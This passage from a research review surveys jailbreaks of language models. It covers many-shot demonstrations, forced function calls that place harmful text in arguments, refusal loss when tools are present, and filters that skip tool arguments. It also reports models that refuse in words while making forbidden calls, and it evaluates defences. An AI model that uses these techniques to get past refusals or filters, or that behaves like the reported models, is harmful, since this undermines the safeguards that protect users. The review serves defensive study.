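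To test whether harmful examples in a prompt act as implicit fine-tuning, researchers could train a copy of the model on the same examples. They could then measure how the model's internal activity on new requests shifts after this training, and how it shifts when the examples are only in the prompt. If the examples do act as fine-tuning, these two shifts should resemble each other much more closely than either resembles the shift caused by harmless text of the same length. Adding and removing the shift would show whether it affects refusals.

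The last step would be to switch off the induction heads and, as a control, to switch off an equal number of other heads instead. If the attack works through pattern copying, harmful examples should lose most of their effect only when the induction heads are off. If random filler still had an effect, that would suggest a separate weakness in handling long prompts. None of the studies discussed here runs all of these tests on the same model.

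## Why refusals are weaker inside function calls

Like demonstrations, function calls change what a model reads before it answers, but they also have the model write its answer as an argument instead of a reply. Wu and colleagues tested refusals in arguments by describing a function whose argument was to be the forbidden text, forcing the model to call it, and checking whether the argument contained a harmful answer.

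The 2024 test used 50 AdvBench requests against five commercial models and one open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, although it was also one of the models under attack.

| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% |
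| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% |
| Mean | 85% | 97% |

The abstract of Wu and colleagues' paper gives an average success rate of "over 90%", which is true only with up to five attempts. They call the one-attempt and five-attempt conditions "1-shot" and "5-shot", using "shot" to mean an attempt rather than a demonstration. They requested a different type of content in each attempt and stopped at the first success.

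The number of attempts also affects Wu and colleagues' claim to have outperformed three older attacks on every model. When their own attack was limited to a single attempt, one of the older attacks did better on GPT-4o (92% against 80%) and equally well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They don't state how many attempts they allowed the older attacks.

On Gemini 1.5 Pro, five independent attempts with a 58% chance each would have produced at least one success on about 99% of the 50 requests. The actual figure was 86%, with seven requests failing all five times. Gemini therefore refused some requests more consistently than others. The order of the attempts may explain part of the shortfall, since the researchers tried the most suitable type of content first and the later attempts may have been weaker.

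With 50 requests, the 95% Wilson interval for Gemini's 86% success rate runs from 74% to 93%, and even a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 93%. Wu and colleagues don't report checking the judge against human labels, but false positives can't account for most of the effect, because the researchers recorded no successes when they sent the same text to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a chat message.

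Function calls do not always get past a model's refusals. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 attempt in which other researchers tried to jailbreak GPT-4 with three different functions and failed with all of them. But once a model has written a harmful function argument, it may not go back to refusing in its next message. With up to five attempts per request, Wu and colleagues got GPT-4o to include harmful text in its final reply to the user for 96% of requests.

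Later work extended these attacks to structured data and to sequences of calls. *BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) reports an average success rate of 89% across 13 models for an attack based on structured data, as judged by a language model with human verification. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its multi-step attack on function-calling models from five providers had a higher average success rate than the other methods it tested.

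### Forced calls and the function format

Wu and colleagues propose three causes. Models may have had less safety training for function calls than for chat. Users can force a call, so the model can't decline to make it. Providers' safety filters may not check function arguments.

To test the first idea, the researchers sent the text of the function definition as an ordinary chat message. To test the second, they kept the function but let the model decide whether to call it. The table compares the results with the five-attempt rates for forced calls.

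| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced function call | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Function available, call optional | 2% | 34% | 32% |
| Same text as a chat message | 12% | 0% | 4% |

When the text moves into chat, the model writes a reply instead of a function argument and is also free to refuse. Either change could contribute to the drop in chat, which Wu and colleagues take as confirmation that function calls are less well aligned. The bottom two rows make a fairer comparison because the model could decline in both.

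On GPT-4o, forcing the call explains nearly all of the effect. With the call optional, the attack did no better than in chat, and the gap between 2% and 12% is only five requests, which could be chance. The function format also mattered on the other two models. The attack's success rate rose from 0% in chat to 34% with an optional call on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 4% to 32% on Gemini. The 95% intervals for chat and optional calls don't overlap on either model. Forcing the call added another 64 percentage points on Claude and 54 on Gemini.

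The same vulnerability can therefore have different causes in different models. Wu and colleagues tested only one function, and a different definition might have changed how much of the vulnerability came from the format and how much from the forced call.

Anthropic's newest models don't allow forced calls, so the results with an optional call are more relevant to them. However, rates from 2024 can't predict how a much newer model would behave.

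### Refusing inside a required field

As Wu and colleagues say, a model cannot refuse a forced call, but it can still refuse in the argument, which can contain any text, including an apology. Their claim that the model has to provide a relevant answer there is too strong, since some of the same models refused in the argument when given a notice to do so. Forcing the call removes the usual place for a refusal, and models may have had little training in refusing anywhere else.

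A required field can also push models to invent answers on harmless tasks. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested whether models would report people's sentiment when there was no data on their reactions. In free text, an instruction not to guess cut invented answers from 39% to 4%. When the output format had a required field for the answer, GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 100% of trials, with or without the instruction. On phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the instruction cut the rate from 100% to zero. These comparisons used only ten trials per model.

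A model's size did not determine whether it resisted. In all 40 trials, Claude Haiku, the smallest of three Claude models in the study, explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. The larger Claude Sonnet invented answers in 90% of trials. *PhantomFill* plausibly attributes such differences to training, but comparing finished models can't show which part of their training was responsible. Inventing an opinion is very different from writing dangerous instructions, so the result mainly shows that a required field can override a clear instruction even in a 2026 model.

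OpenAI's structured outputs feature makes a model's output match a format chosen by the developer. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists function calling as one of the feature's two forms. According to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the model can still refuse an unsafe request, in which case the response contains a separate refusal message instead of output in the required format. This makes refusals easy for software to detect, but it doesn't ensure that the model refuses.

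Anthropic's equivalent for function calls is strict tool use. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, it guarantees that function names and inputs match the developer's format. This guarantee concerns the form of an argument, so if the format calls for text, either a harmful answer or a refusal will satisfy it.

### Harmful actions in newer models

Several studies from 2026 test whether refusals learned in chat carry over to function calls. They mostly measure harmful actions, such as retrieving private records, while Wu and colleagues measured harmful text. The 2026 studies are still relevant to the idea that models are less well aligned when calling functions.

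In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) broke the change from chat to function calls into steps. In plain conversation, eight open-weight models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of a set of harmful requests. A system message encouraging tool use, with no tools available, made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models when the researchers made the tools visible but told the models to answer in prose, and fell further when they told the models to act.

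Refusal rates fell by a total of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 94% of requests to refusing 10%, while Gemma-4-12B still refused 78%. Tool visibility alone accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop, after the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to make a call. These models were not forced to call a function, so forced calls can't be the only reason refusals weaken.

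Part of the gap may come from how refusals were measured. In conversation, the researchers used a language model to judge whether the reply was a refusal. When tools were available, they instead checked for calls to the harmful functions. They acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason before acting.

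When tools were present, a simple readout of the models' internal activity, built from conversations alone, could still separate harmful from harmless requests. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5. But a harm signal of the same strength was less likely to lead to a refusal than in conversation, especially for requests that registered as less harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues describe this as a higher threshold for refusal. The result fits the earlier evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

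Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. Across five open-weight models, between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it is not necessarily more careful than the others, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

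In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from making any call. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

The two studies disagree about what the shift in this signal means. Gupta and colleagues call it a refusal signal, but they derived it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, much as Rodríguez and colleagues derived their harm signal. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shifted the models' activity along this direction, but no more than along directions chosen at random. The shift may therefore be a general effect of adding tools to the prompt rather than a specific weakening of the response to harm.

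Neither result shows that developers gave function calls too little safety training. Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gap comes from pretraining, safety training, tool-use training, or some combination. Wu and colleagues' explanation is reasonable, but these studies did not compare models that differed only in how much safety training they received for function calls.

### A refusal and a call in the same turn

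A model can also refuse in words but still make the call. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models harmful requests together with a web address and a function for fetching the page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their calls. Fetching a page is not itself harmful, and a model might reasonably read it before declining, but on average across the models, 74.5% of the responses that followed a call were harmful.

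A model could also respond harmfully without calling the function. Mistral-7B called the function on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge to most of the others, and its overall rate of harmful responses was 67%. A test that checked only function calls would have made it look like the safest of the seven models.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found similar contradictions in six more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tests used jailbreak scenarios in fields such as finance and medicine, and software rules decided whether a call was forbidden. When the system message had no safety wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of tests, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%.

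Most of that difference came from how often the models used tools. Claude made no calls in 74% of its tests. In tests with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Making fewer calls did make Claude safer in these scenarios, but its high score isn't good evidence that it is better at telling permitted calls from forbidden ones.

GPT-5.2 was the model that most often refused in writing while also making a forbidden call. When the system message encouraged tool use, 79% of its written refusals came with such a call. The scoring was strict, since in most of the fields any call to a function that retrieves sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever the model later did with the data. Even so, a company that tested only the model's written replies would have missed these calls.

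*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. In its main comparison, the models took harmful actions only when they had tools, but this is partly true by definition because a model without tools can't take any.

### Whether providers' filters check arguments

The first evidence that filters overlook function arguments was indirect. Wu and colleagues noticed that the safety filter on Google's developer interface blocked 34% and 30% of requests under two older attacks, but none under the function-call attack. The attacks used different text, so the filter may have processed the function definitions and arguments but failed to classify them as harmful.

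Documentation from two large cloud companies that host models for other businesses confirms this kind of gap. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains that Amazon's optional safety filter checks ordinary prompts and replies, but not function definitions, the arguments the model writes or the results the functions return.

Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* describes a similar limit. The company's filter does not scan function calls when a developer uses a model directly. It can scan calls made by agents (models set up to carry out tasks with tools) built in Microsoft's service, but this feature is still in preview. The developer has to switch on this scan separately, because an agent's filter settings replace those of the underlying model.

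Developers can add the missing check themselves. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that arguments "pass through unchecked" and provides code that sends each one to the filter before the function runs. This protects an honest developer whose users might misuse an application, but not against an attacker who is the developer, since they have no reason to install the check and can read the argument as soon as the model returns it.

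The companies that train the models also have their own filters. Since Claude 4, classifiers have been able to stop a response while the model is still writing it, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. They could also stop a harmful function argument partway through if they read arguments as well as replies. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini filters that developers can adjust are off by default, but protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. With the default settings, an application therefore relies mainly on Gemini's own refusals for other kinds of harm, whether the harmful text is in a reply or an argument.

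### A protective notice in the function description

Wu and colleagues discuss four defences: letting the model decide whether to make a call, giving function calls as much safety training as chat, filtering function calls, and adding a protective notice to the prompt. The experiment with optional calls suggests that the first defence would reduce the attack's success considerably, but developers would then need other ways to make sure that the model calls a function when they need it to.

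The notice is the only measure that the researchers tested as a defence. In it, they told the model to check that a function was safe before calling it and, if it was not, to return an apology as the argument. They tried the notice in two places on four of the six models.

| Position of the notice | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 100% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
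| End of the user's message | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| End of the function description | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Placing the notice at the end of the function description cut the success rate to zero on three models and to 10% on GPT-4 Turbo. These are large effects for a single sentence, even allowing for the small sample.

In Wu and colleagues' threat model, the user who wants the harmful answer also writes the function description and can leave the notice out. The provider would have to add it after receiving the request. OpenAI could in principle do this, because its software already inserts function definitions into the system message. The notice is more practical for a developer who writes an application's functions and lets other people send only ordinary messages, but those people can't define a malicious function anyway.

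The researchers did not test whether the notice makes models refuse harmless calls. A notice that made a model return apologies instead of search terms or email text would soon break an application. They also did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the notice. They acknowledge that their single function does not represent the range of possible attacks, and that variants were already circulating when they published.

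Studies of harmful actions suggest that written warnings are less dependable than one would expect from the zeros. Nawal and colleagues tried a safety warning in the system message, a function description that discouraged unsafe calls, and both together. Across the six models with complete results, these measures reduced calls on harmful requests by an average of 14.2 percentage points. With both in place, the models still made the call on 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

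Cartagena and Teixeira saw larger improvements from safety wording in the system message. With the wording, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of tests, up from 31%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 95%, up from 80%. All six models improved, though DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 38%. In about 5% of the tests with the safety wording, a model refused in its reply but still made a forbidden call.

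## Defences built into the model

An attacker who writes the whole prompt can leave out a protective notice, but can't remove a defence trained into a model that a company hosts. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that anyone can undo such training on an open-weight model. Many-shot attacks allow an unusually precise test of trained-in defences, because the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer falls roughly as a power law, *C* × *n*^(−*α*), where *n* is the number of demonstrations. A defence can raise the intercept, which depends on *C*, or flatten the slope by lowering *α*.

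### Delaying an attack and stopping it

Solving the power law for *n* gives the number of demonstrations that brings the NLL down to a chosen level *L*:

*n* = (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*)

With the invented constants used earlier, *C* = 10 and *α* = 0.3, the NLL reaches 1.9 after 256 demonstrations, or a 15% probability of the harmful answer. The table compares this model with two defended versions, one with double the *C* and the other with half the *α*.

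| Demonstrations | No defence | *C* doubled to 20 | *α* halved to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 2,580 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 65,536 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Doubling *C* multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, whatever the attacker's target NLL. Halving *α* squares the number, from 256 to 65,536. In a test with short prompts, doubling *C* would wrongly look like the better defence, because it gives the higher NLL up to about 100 demonstrations.

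The difference matters because a prompt can hold only so much text. Anthropic's longest attacks on Claude 2.0 used 205 demonstrations and nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per demonstration. At that rate, 2,580 demonstrations would take up about 880,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window, while 65,536 would take up 22 million. Halving *α* also only delays the attack, but by far more. If *α* fell to zero, extra demonstrations would have no effect. A high enough floor under the NLL (the constant *K* in the full formula) would also stop the attack.

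Raising the intercept can still be worthwhile. On Claude 2.0's prose answers, the exponent was probably closer to 0.08 than 0.3, and with an exponent that small, a 10% increase in *C* more than triples the number of demonstrations needed. Anthropic accepts that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but objects that attackers can combine demonstrations with other jailbreaks, which can lower the intercept again.

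### Training on attacks of up to ten demonstrations

Anthropic first measured the power law at several points during ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training went on, so harmful answers became less likely at any given number of demonstrations. The exponent did not fall, so each doubling of the demonstrations helped the attacker as much as before.

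Reinforcement learning can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which could raise the NLL of a harmful answer without making the model safer. To check this, the researchers recalculated the NLL at different settings of temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability. The best temperature lowered the NLL slightly, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

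They then trained models to resist the attack. Each supervised example contained one to ten demonstrations and ended with a harmless answer. The demonstrations covered every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and the longest training run used about 1.07 billion tokens. On attacks of up to 30 demonstrations, this training raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged.

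Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave the same result. The researchers replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations. Raising the share of these attacks to as much as half of all training prompts made no qualitative difference. They saw no significant change in the floor *K* under either method.

Demonstrations of harmful answers still made the supervised models more likely to give harmful answers, although demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made harmless ones more likely, presumably because the models already gave them. Anthropic concluded that none of the training it had tried would protect models at every prompt length, but it did not rule out that a qualitatively different kind could.

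### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery reported in 2025 that training can flatten the slope. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, 2,400 of which were attacks. Attacks meant to make the model insult the user had 8 to 65 demonstrations, and those meant to get harmful answers had 8 to 49, with 24 attacks at each length for each aim. Every attack ended with the model refusing or answering politely, and they trained the model only on that last response. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

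In the second defence tested, the company hosting the model strips the real role markers from what users type, so an attacker has to mark the turns of the invented dialogue in some other way. Half of the training attacks used the real markers and half used imitations.

The table shows the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged inappropriate, averaged over the two. Each figure comes from 100 prompts with 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests.

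| Test set | No defence | Markers stripped | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as in training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Training nearly eliminated successful attacks, including on two sets of requests from sources the researchers had not used in training. On the first set, the trained model responded inappropriately less often under attack than the original model did without any demonstrations, which was 5% to 8% of the time. The samples are small, however, so a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

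The slopes improved too, though not equally. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a line to the logarithm of the NLL, and its slope is the change in that logarithm each time the number of demonstrations doubles. After training, the slope was zero or slightly positive on three of the four sets, so more demonstrations no longer helped the attacker. On the first set of harmful requests, it was still negative, at −0.011.

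### Stripping the role markers

Stripping the markers worked as well as training on all three sets of harmful requests, and it left the model's weights unchanged. It was much less effective against insults, where one judge, Claude, rated 73% of the responses as inappropriate and the other, GPT-4 Turbo, rated 54%.

On the first set of harmful requests, stripping almost eliminated successful attacks, even though the slope of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) stayed at −0.022, twice as steep as after training. This was because the NLL started high enough to stay above the range where attacks succeed through 48 demonstrations. Longer prompts could still have lowered it into that range.

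Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping worked partly because their model was too weak to understand unfamiliar markers. A more capable model might recognize the imitation as a dialogue and continue it. In Anthropic's insults test, changing the role labels seemed to make the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective, which supports this concern. Stripping also requires control over the model's input, so it can't protect an open-weight model run by someone else.

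### The cost to ordinary use

A model could resist these attacks simply by refusing more often or ignoring examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for excessive refusals with 200 requests that deserve a refusal and 200 harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and no fewer of the harmful ones. It was also just as good at learning a rule from rows of ones and zeros, with up to 64 examples in the prompt. On MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, it scored 7.73 compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

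The training clearly made the model worse at long ordinary conversations. Judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the trained model's only about 20%. They rarely considered either reply inappropriate, but the trained model had lost some of the original's explanatory style. The researchers think more varied conversations in the training data would reduce this problem.

The researchers tried another version of the training in which the model also trained on the invented assistant's harmful messages. They hoped it would learn to tell these messages from its own. This version flattened the slopes very well and passed the tests of ordinary ability, but the researchers rejected it as too dangerous because the model might be learning to behave badly.

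### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the imitation role markers in their training attacks. They say that without those examples, the trained model did not generalize beyond its training set. Training therefore complements stripping the markers by preparing the model for the attacks that remain possible after stripping.

The length of the training attacks may also matter. Anthropic trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48, so their model was never tested on an attack longer than the longest in its training. But if length were the whole explanation, the line for Anthropic's trained models should have been flat up to ten demonstrations and fallen after that. Anthropic instead reports a single exponent that barely changed.

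Evidence from a different kind of attack also suggests that short training examples can be enough. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that add a string of optimized text to the end of a request. It finds that training on strings of length proportional to √*M* is enough to defend against strings of length *M*, so an attack four times as long would require training strings only twice as long. The proof covers a simplified model, but tests on real language models showed the same relationship. The rule may not carry over to demonstrations, because each one adds evidence about how the assistant behaves.

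The amount of training can't explain the disagreement. The 4,000 examples had at most 8,192 tokens each, or 33 million in total, while Anthropic's longest supervised run used more than 30 times as many tokens.

The size of the model might matter more. In Anthropic's tests, larger models learned faster from demonstrations, so an 8-billion-parameter model may be easier to protect than a larger one. Arora and colleagues found something similar in tiny models trained on artificial sequences. Further training to favour one type of sequence changed the larger models' initial predictions much more slowly than the smaller models'. Their largest model had only 114 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about commercial systems.

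The two studies also measured success differently, since only Ackerman and Panickssery divided the NLL by the answer's length. If all the answers were equally long, the division would lower the line on a log-log plot without changing its slope, so it probably doesn't explain why only one of the slopes changed.

A more important difference is that Anthropic judged its training by NLL alone, while Ackerman and Panickssery also had judges read the responses. Most of a long answer's NLL comes from its exact wording, which harmful demonstrations can make more predictable even for a model that would refuse the request. On the first set of harmful requests, the trained Llama model's NLL still fell with each doubling of the number of demonstrations, yet 98% of its responses were appropriate at 48 demonstrations. Anthropic's trained models might also have refused almost everything at 30 demonstrations.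 The studies therefore disagree about the slope, but not necessarily about how often a trained model would comply with attacks of the lengths they tested.

The studies differed in all these ways at once, so nobody can say which difference was decisive. A better experiment would train several copies of one model, varying the length of the attacks and the use of imitation markers separately. It would then test every copy on prompts several times longer than those in training.

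### What the short prompts leave untested

The published results for the trained Llama model stop at 48 demonstrations because Ackerman and Panickssery worked with a context window of 8,192 tokens. They acknowledge that the slope might start to fall again in longer attacks, but think this is unlikely because Anthropic saw no change of slope over hundreds of demonstrations. They suggest that training on longer attacks might fix the problem if it arose. However, Anthropic studied models whose slope had never been flattened, so its results can't show that a flattened slope stays flat.

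Even the existing trend is a concern on the first set of harmful requests, because Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would start to give harmful answers at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. The estimate is rough, since even with the intercept fixed at its published value, the margin of error in the slope allows anything from about 200 to more than 2,000 demonstrations.

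They describe 32,000 tokens as four times the model's context window. However, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tested Llama 3.1 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the model can accept an attack of that length. On this set of requests, the training may only have made the attack require a longer prompt than the experiment could test.

### Meta's safety training for long prompts

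Meta had already tried a similar defence on a larger scale, fine-tuning its models on examples in which safe behaviour follows demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. According to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this effectively neutralized longer attacks, even those with 256 demonstrations, with little or no effect on false refusals or most measures of helpfulness.

Meta tested the models with an invented conversation full of unsafe exchanges, followed by an unrelated request. In a second test, the models answered questions about long documents containing information that could be misused. On both tests, Llama 3 405B was safer than one unnamed competitor and refused fewer harmless requests. It was much safer than a second competitor but refused more harmless requests.

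Other researchers report less encouraging results for the smallest model in the family. Without Ackerman and Panickssery's additional training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's safety training, gave inappropriate answers to between a fifth and nearly half of the harmful requests. Arora and colleagues also concluded that instruction tuning had failed to prevent many-shot jailbreaking in Llama 3.1 8B.

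Model size may explain some of the gap, since Meta's published comparisons with competitors are for a model with about 50 times as many parameters. But "effectively neutralizing" is too strong a description of the 8-billion-parameter model, because 48 or fewer demonstrations often jailbroke it.

The more recent GPT-OSS-20B, which Dai and Patel suspect OpenAI trained to resist such attacks, comes closer to the ideal of a flat slope.

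Safety training could also cover the text that models write as function arguments. Meta's testers found that forcing early versions of Llama 3 to use a tool could make them write harmful inputs for it, and Meta says it used findings like these to improve its safety training data.

### Letting the model reason for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested whether writing more helps against several kinds of attack, including many-shot attacks. The tests used two OpenAI models that are now old, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no special training against the attacks.

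Most of the many-shot tests used arithmetic and other mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker had filled with examples of wrong answers. In one version, every example gave the answer 42. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

A published sample of a model's reasoning suggests why. After 22 examples, the model considered answering 42, as the pattern suggested, but then went back to the instruction to ignore the passage and decided not to give that answer. However, when the examples gave seven times the correct answer, a little reasoning made the attack more successful at first, probably because the model needs to do some work to follow that pattern.

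The results for harmful requests were much less clear. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on requests from StrongREJECT, and up to 25% of the time on reworded versions. More reasoning brought no obvious improvement. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the requests rather than a failure of reasoning. They found nothing illegal in one response, about plagiarism in the past, that the automatic judge had counted as harmful. The success rate on the original requests was also already so low that there was little room for improvement.

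A test with human attackers gives better evidence that reasoning can help protect real safety policies, though it wasn't limited to many-shot attacks. Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its rules on subjects such as extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The benefit did not grow steadily, as the averages for the three middle levels were all between 15.6 and 16.8.

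Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attack designed to make a model reason less worked on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning, and also for unusually long reasoning, because attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where a model had reasoned longest for its setting. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops.

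These experiments did not measure NLL, so they can't show whether reasoning changes the intercept or the slope. In the mathematics tests, attacks succeeded more often with longer prompts and less often when the model reasoned for longer. Protection therefore depends on how much computing the developer will pay for.

Later work on open models confirms that the benefit depends on the task. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 reasoning models between 100 and 16,000 tokens to reason with. With more tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions in a prompt-injection test to about 75%. On plain harmful requests, the models barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% at every setting.

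More reasoning can make a model less safe if the attacker can read the reasoning. If each token of reasoning has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that *L* tokens reveal something harmful is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, which rises with *L*. In Wu, Xiang and colleagues' tests with harmful requests, the share of reasoning texts without unsafe content fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer, whatever the final answer was. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, but users of open-weight models can read all of it.

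Training and reasoning may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when an attack resembles what the model saw in training, so it adds more protection to models that are already robust. Its experiments include attacks on models that process images. If the same holds for attacks that use demonstrations, a model trained on many-shot attacks should gain more from reasoning than o1-preview and o1-mini did, since OpenAI had trained neither to resist such attacks.

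## Defences around the model

A company that hosts a model can also defend it without retraining. The company can add text to each prompt, check prompts and answers with a separate classifier, limit prompt length, or watch for accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks. None of these measures protects an open-weight model that somebody else runs.

### Refusals placed before the attack

Wei and colleagues showed in their few-shot attack study that examples of compliance can weaken a model's refusals, and they also tested whether examples of refusal could strengthen them. They put one or two harmful requests, each answered with a refusal, at the start of the conversation, before the attacker's demonstrations. The table shows the attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B.

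| Refusals added | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

When the attack used ten demonstrations, the first example refusal cut the odds of success by a factor of nearly five, and the second by a factor of only about 1.1. In the simplest version of Wei and colleagues' own theory, each example shifts the balance between a safe part and a harmful part of the model, so the two refusals should have had the same effect.

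With two refusals, the defence added 2% to Vicuna's running time and less than 1% to GPT-4's. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Vicuna's average score fell from 70.3 to 69.8, and GPT-4's rose slightly. Wei and colleagues conclude that their method avoids the false alarms that filters cause, but neither GLUE nor their conversation test focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

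Refusals helped much less against a longer attack. Anthropic placed 20 of them before a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, and the success rate on Claude 2.0 fell only from 61% to 54%. A developer could add more refusals, but Anthropic considers it impractical to adjust their number to the length of each attack.

In the same experiment, a written warning cut the success rate to 2%. The warning, placed before the prompt and again after the final question, told the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. The success rate stayed low with any number of demonstrations tested, from 8 to 205. With 256 test questions, the true rate could be as high as about 4.5%, so chance can't explain the difference between the two defences.

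Anthropic's paper is inconsistent about which questions these were. The main text refers to the deception category, while an appendix describes questions from every category. The 61% success rate without defences fits the appendix better, since the attack averaged 59% across the four categories and 73% on deception alone.

The researchers did not test whether the warning makes a model refuse harmless requests, and they recommend testing this before developers rely on it. The comparison with refusals is also uneven, because the refusals appeared only at the start of the prompt while the warning appeared at both ends. The warning may have worked better because of its position, not its content.

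### The position of the added text

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether safety instructions work less well when they are further from a jailbreak. They put the instructions in the system message of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, then inserted varying amounts of text from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg before a fixed jailbreak. The instructions worked well when they were close to the jailbreak, but their protection shrank as the filler grew. With enough filler, the model did worse than it did with the same filler and no instructions.

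Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the model gives less weight to instructions that are further back. This would explain why the protection disappeared, but not why the instructions became harmful. The jailbreak was also not a many-shot attack, so the experiment shows only that distance can matter.

Chen and colleagues tried to defend Llama-3.1-8B against a many-shot attack by adding one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, at different positions in the prompt. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations and 4.2% with it after the final request. Wei and colleagues had suggested putting safe examples after the conversation but had not tried it.

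The next table gives the results for all four models with the refusal at the end.

| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, defended | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
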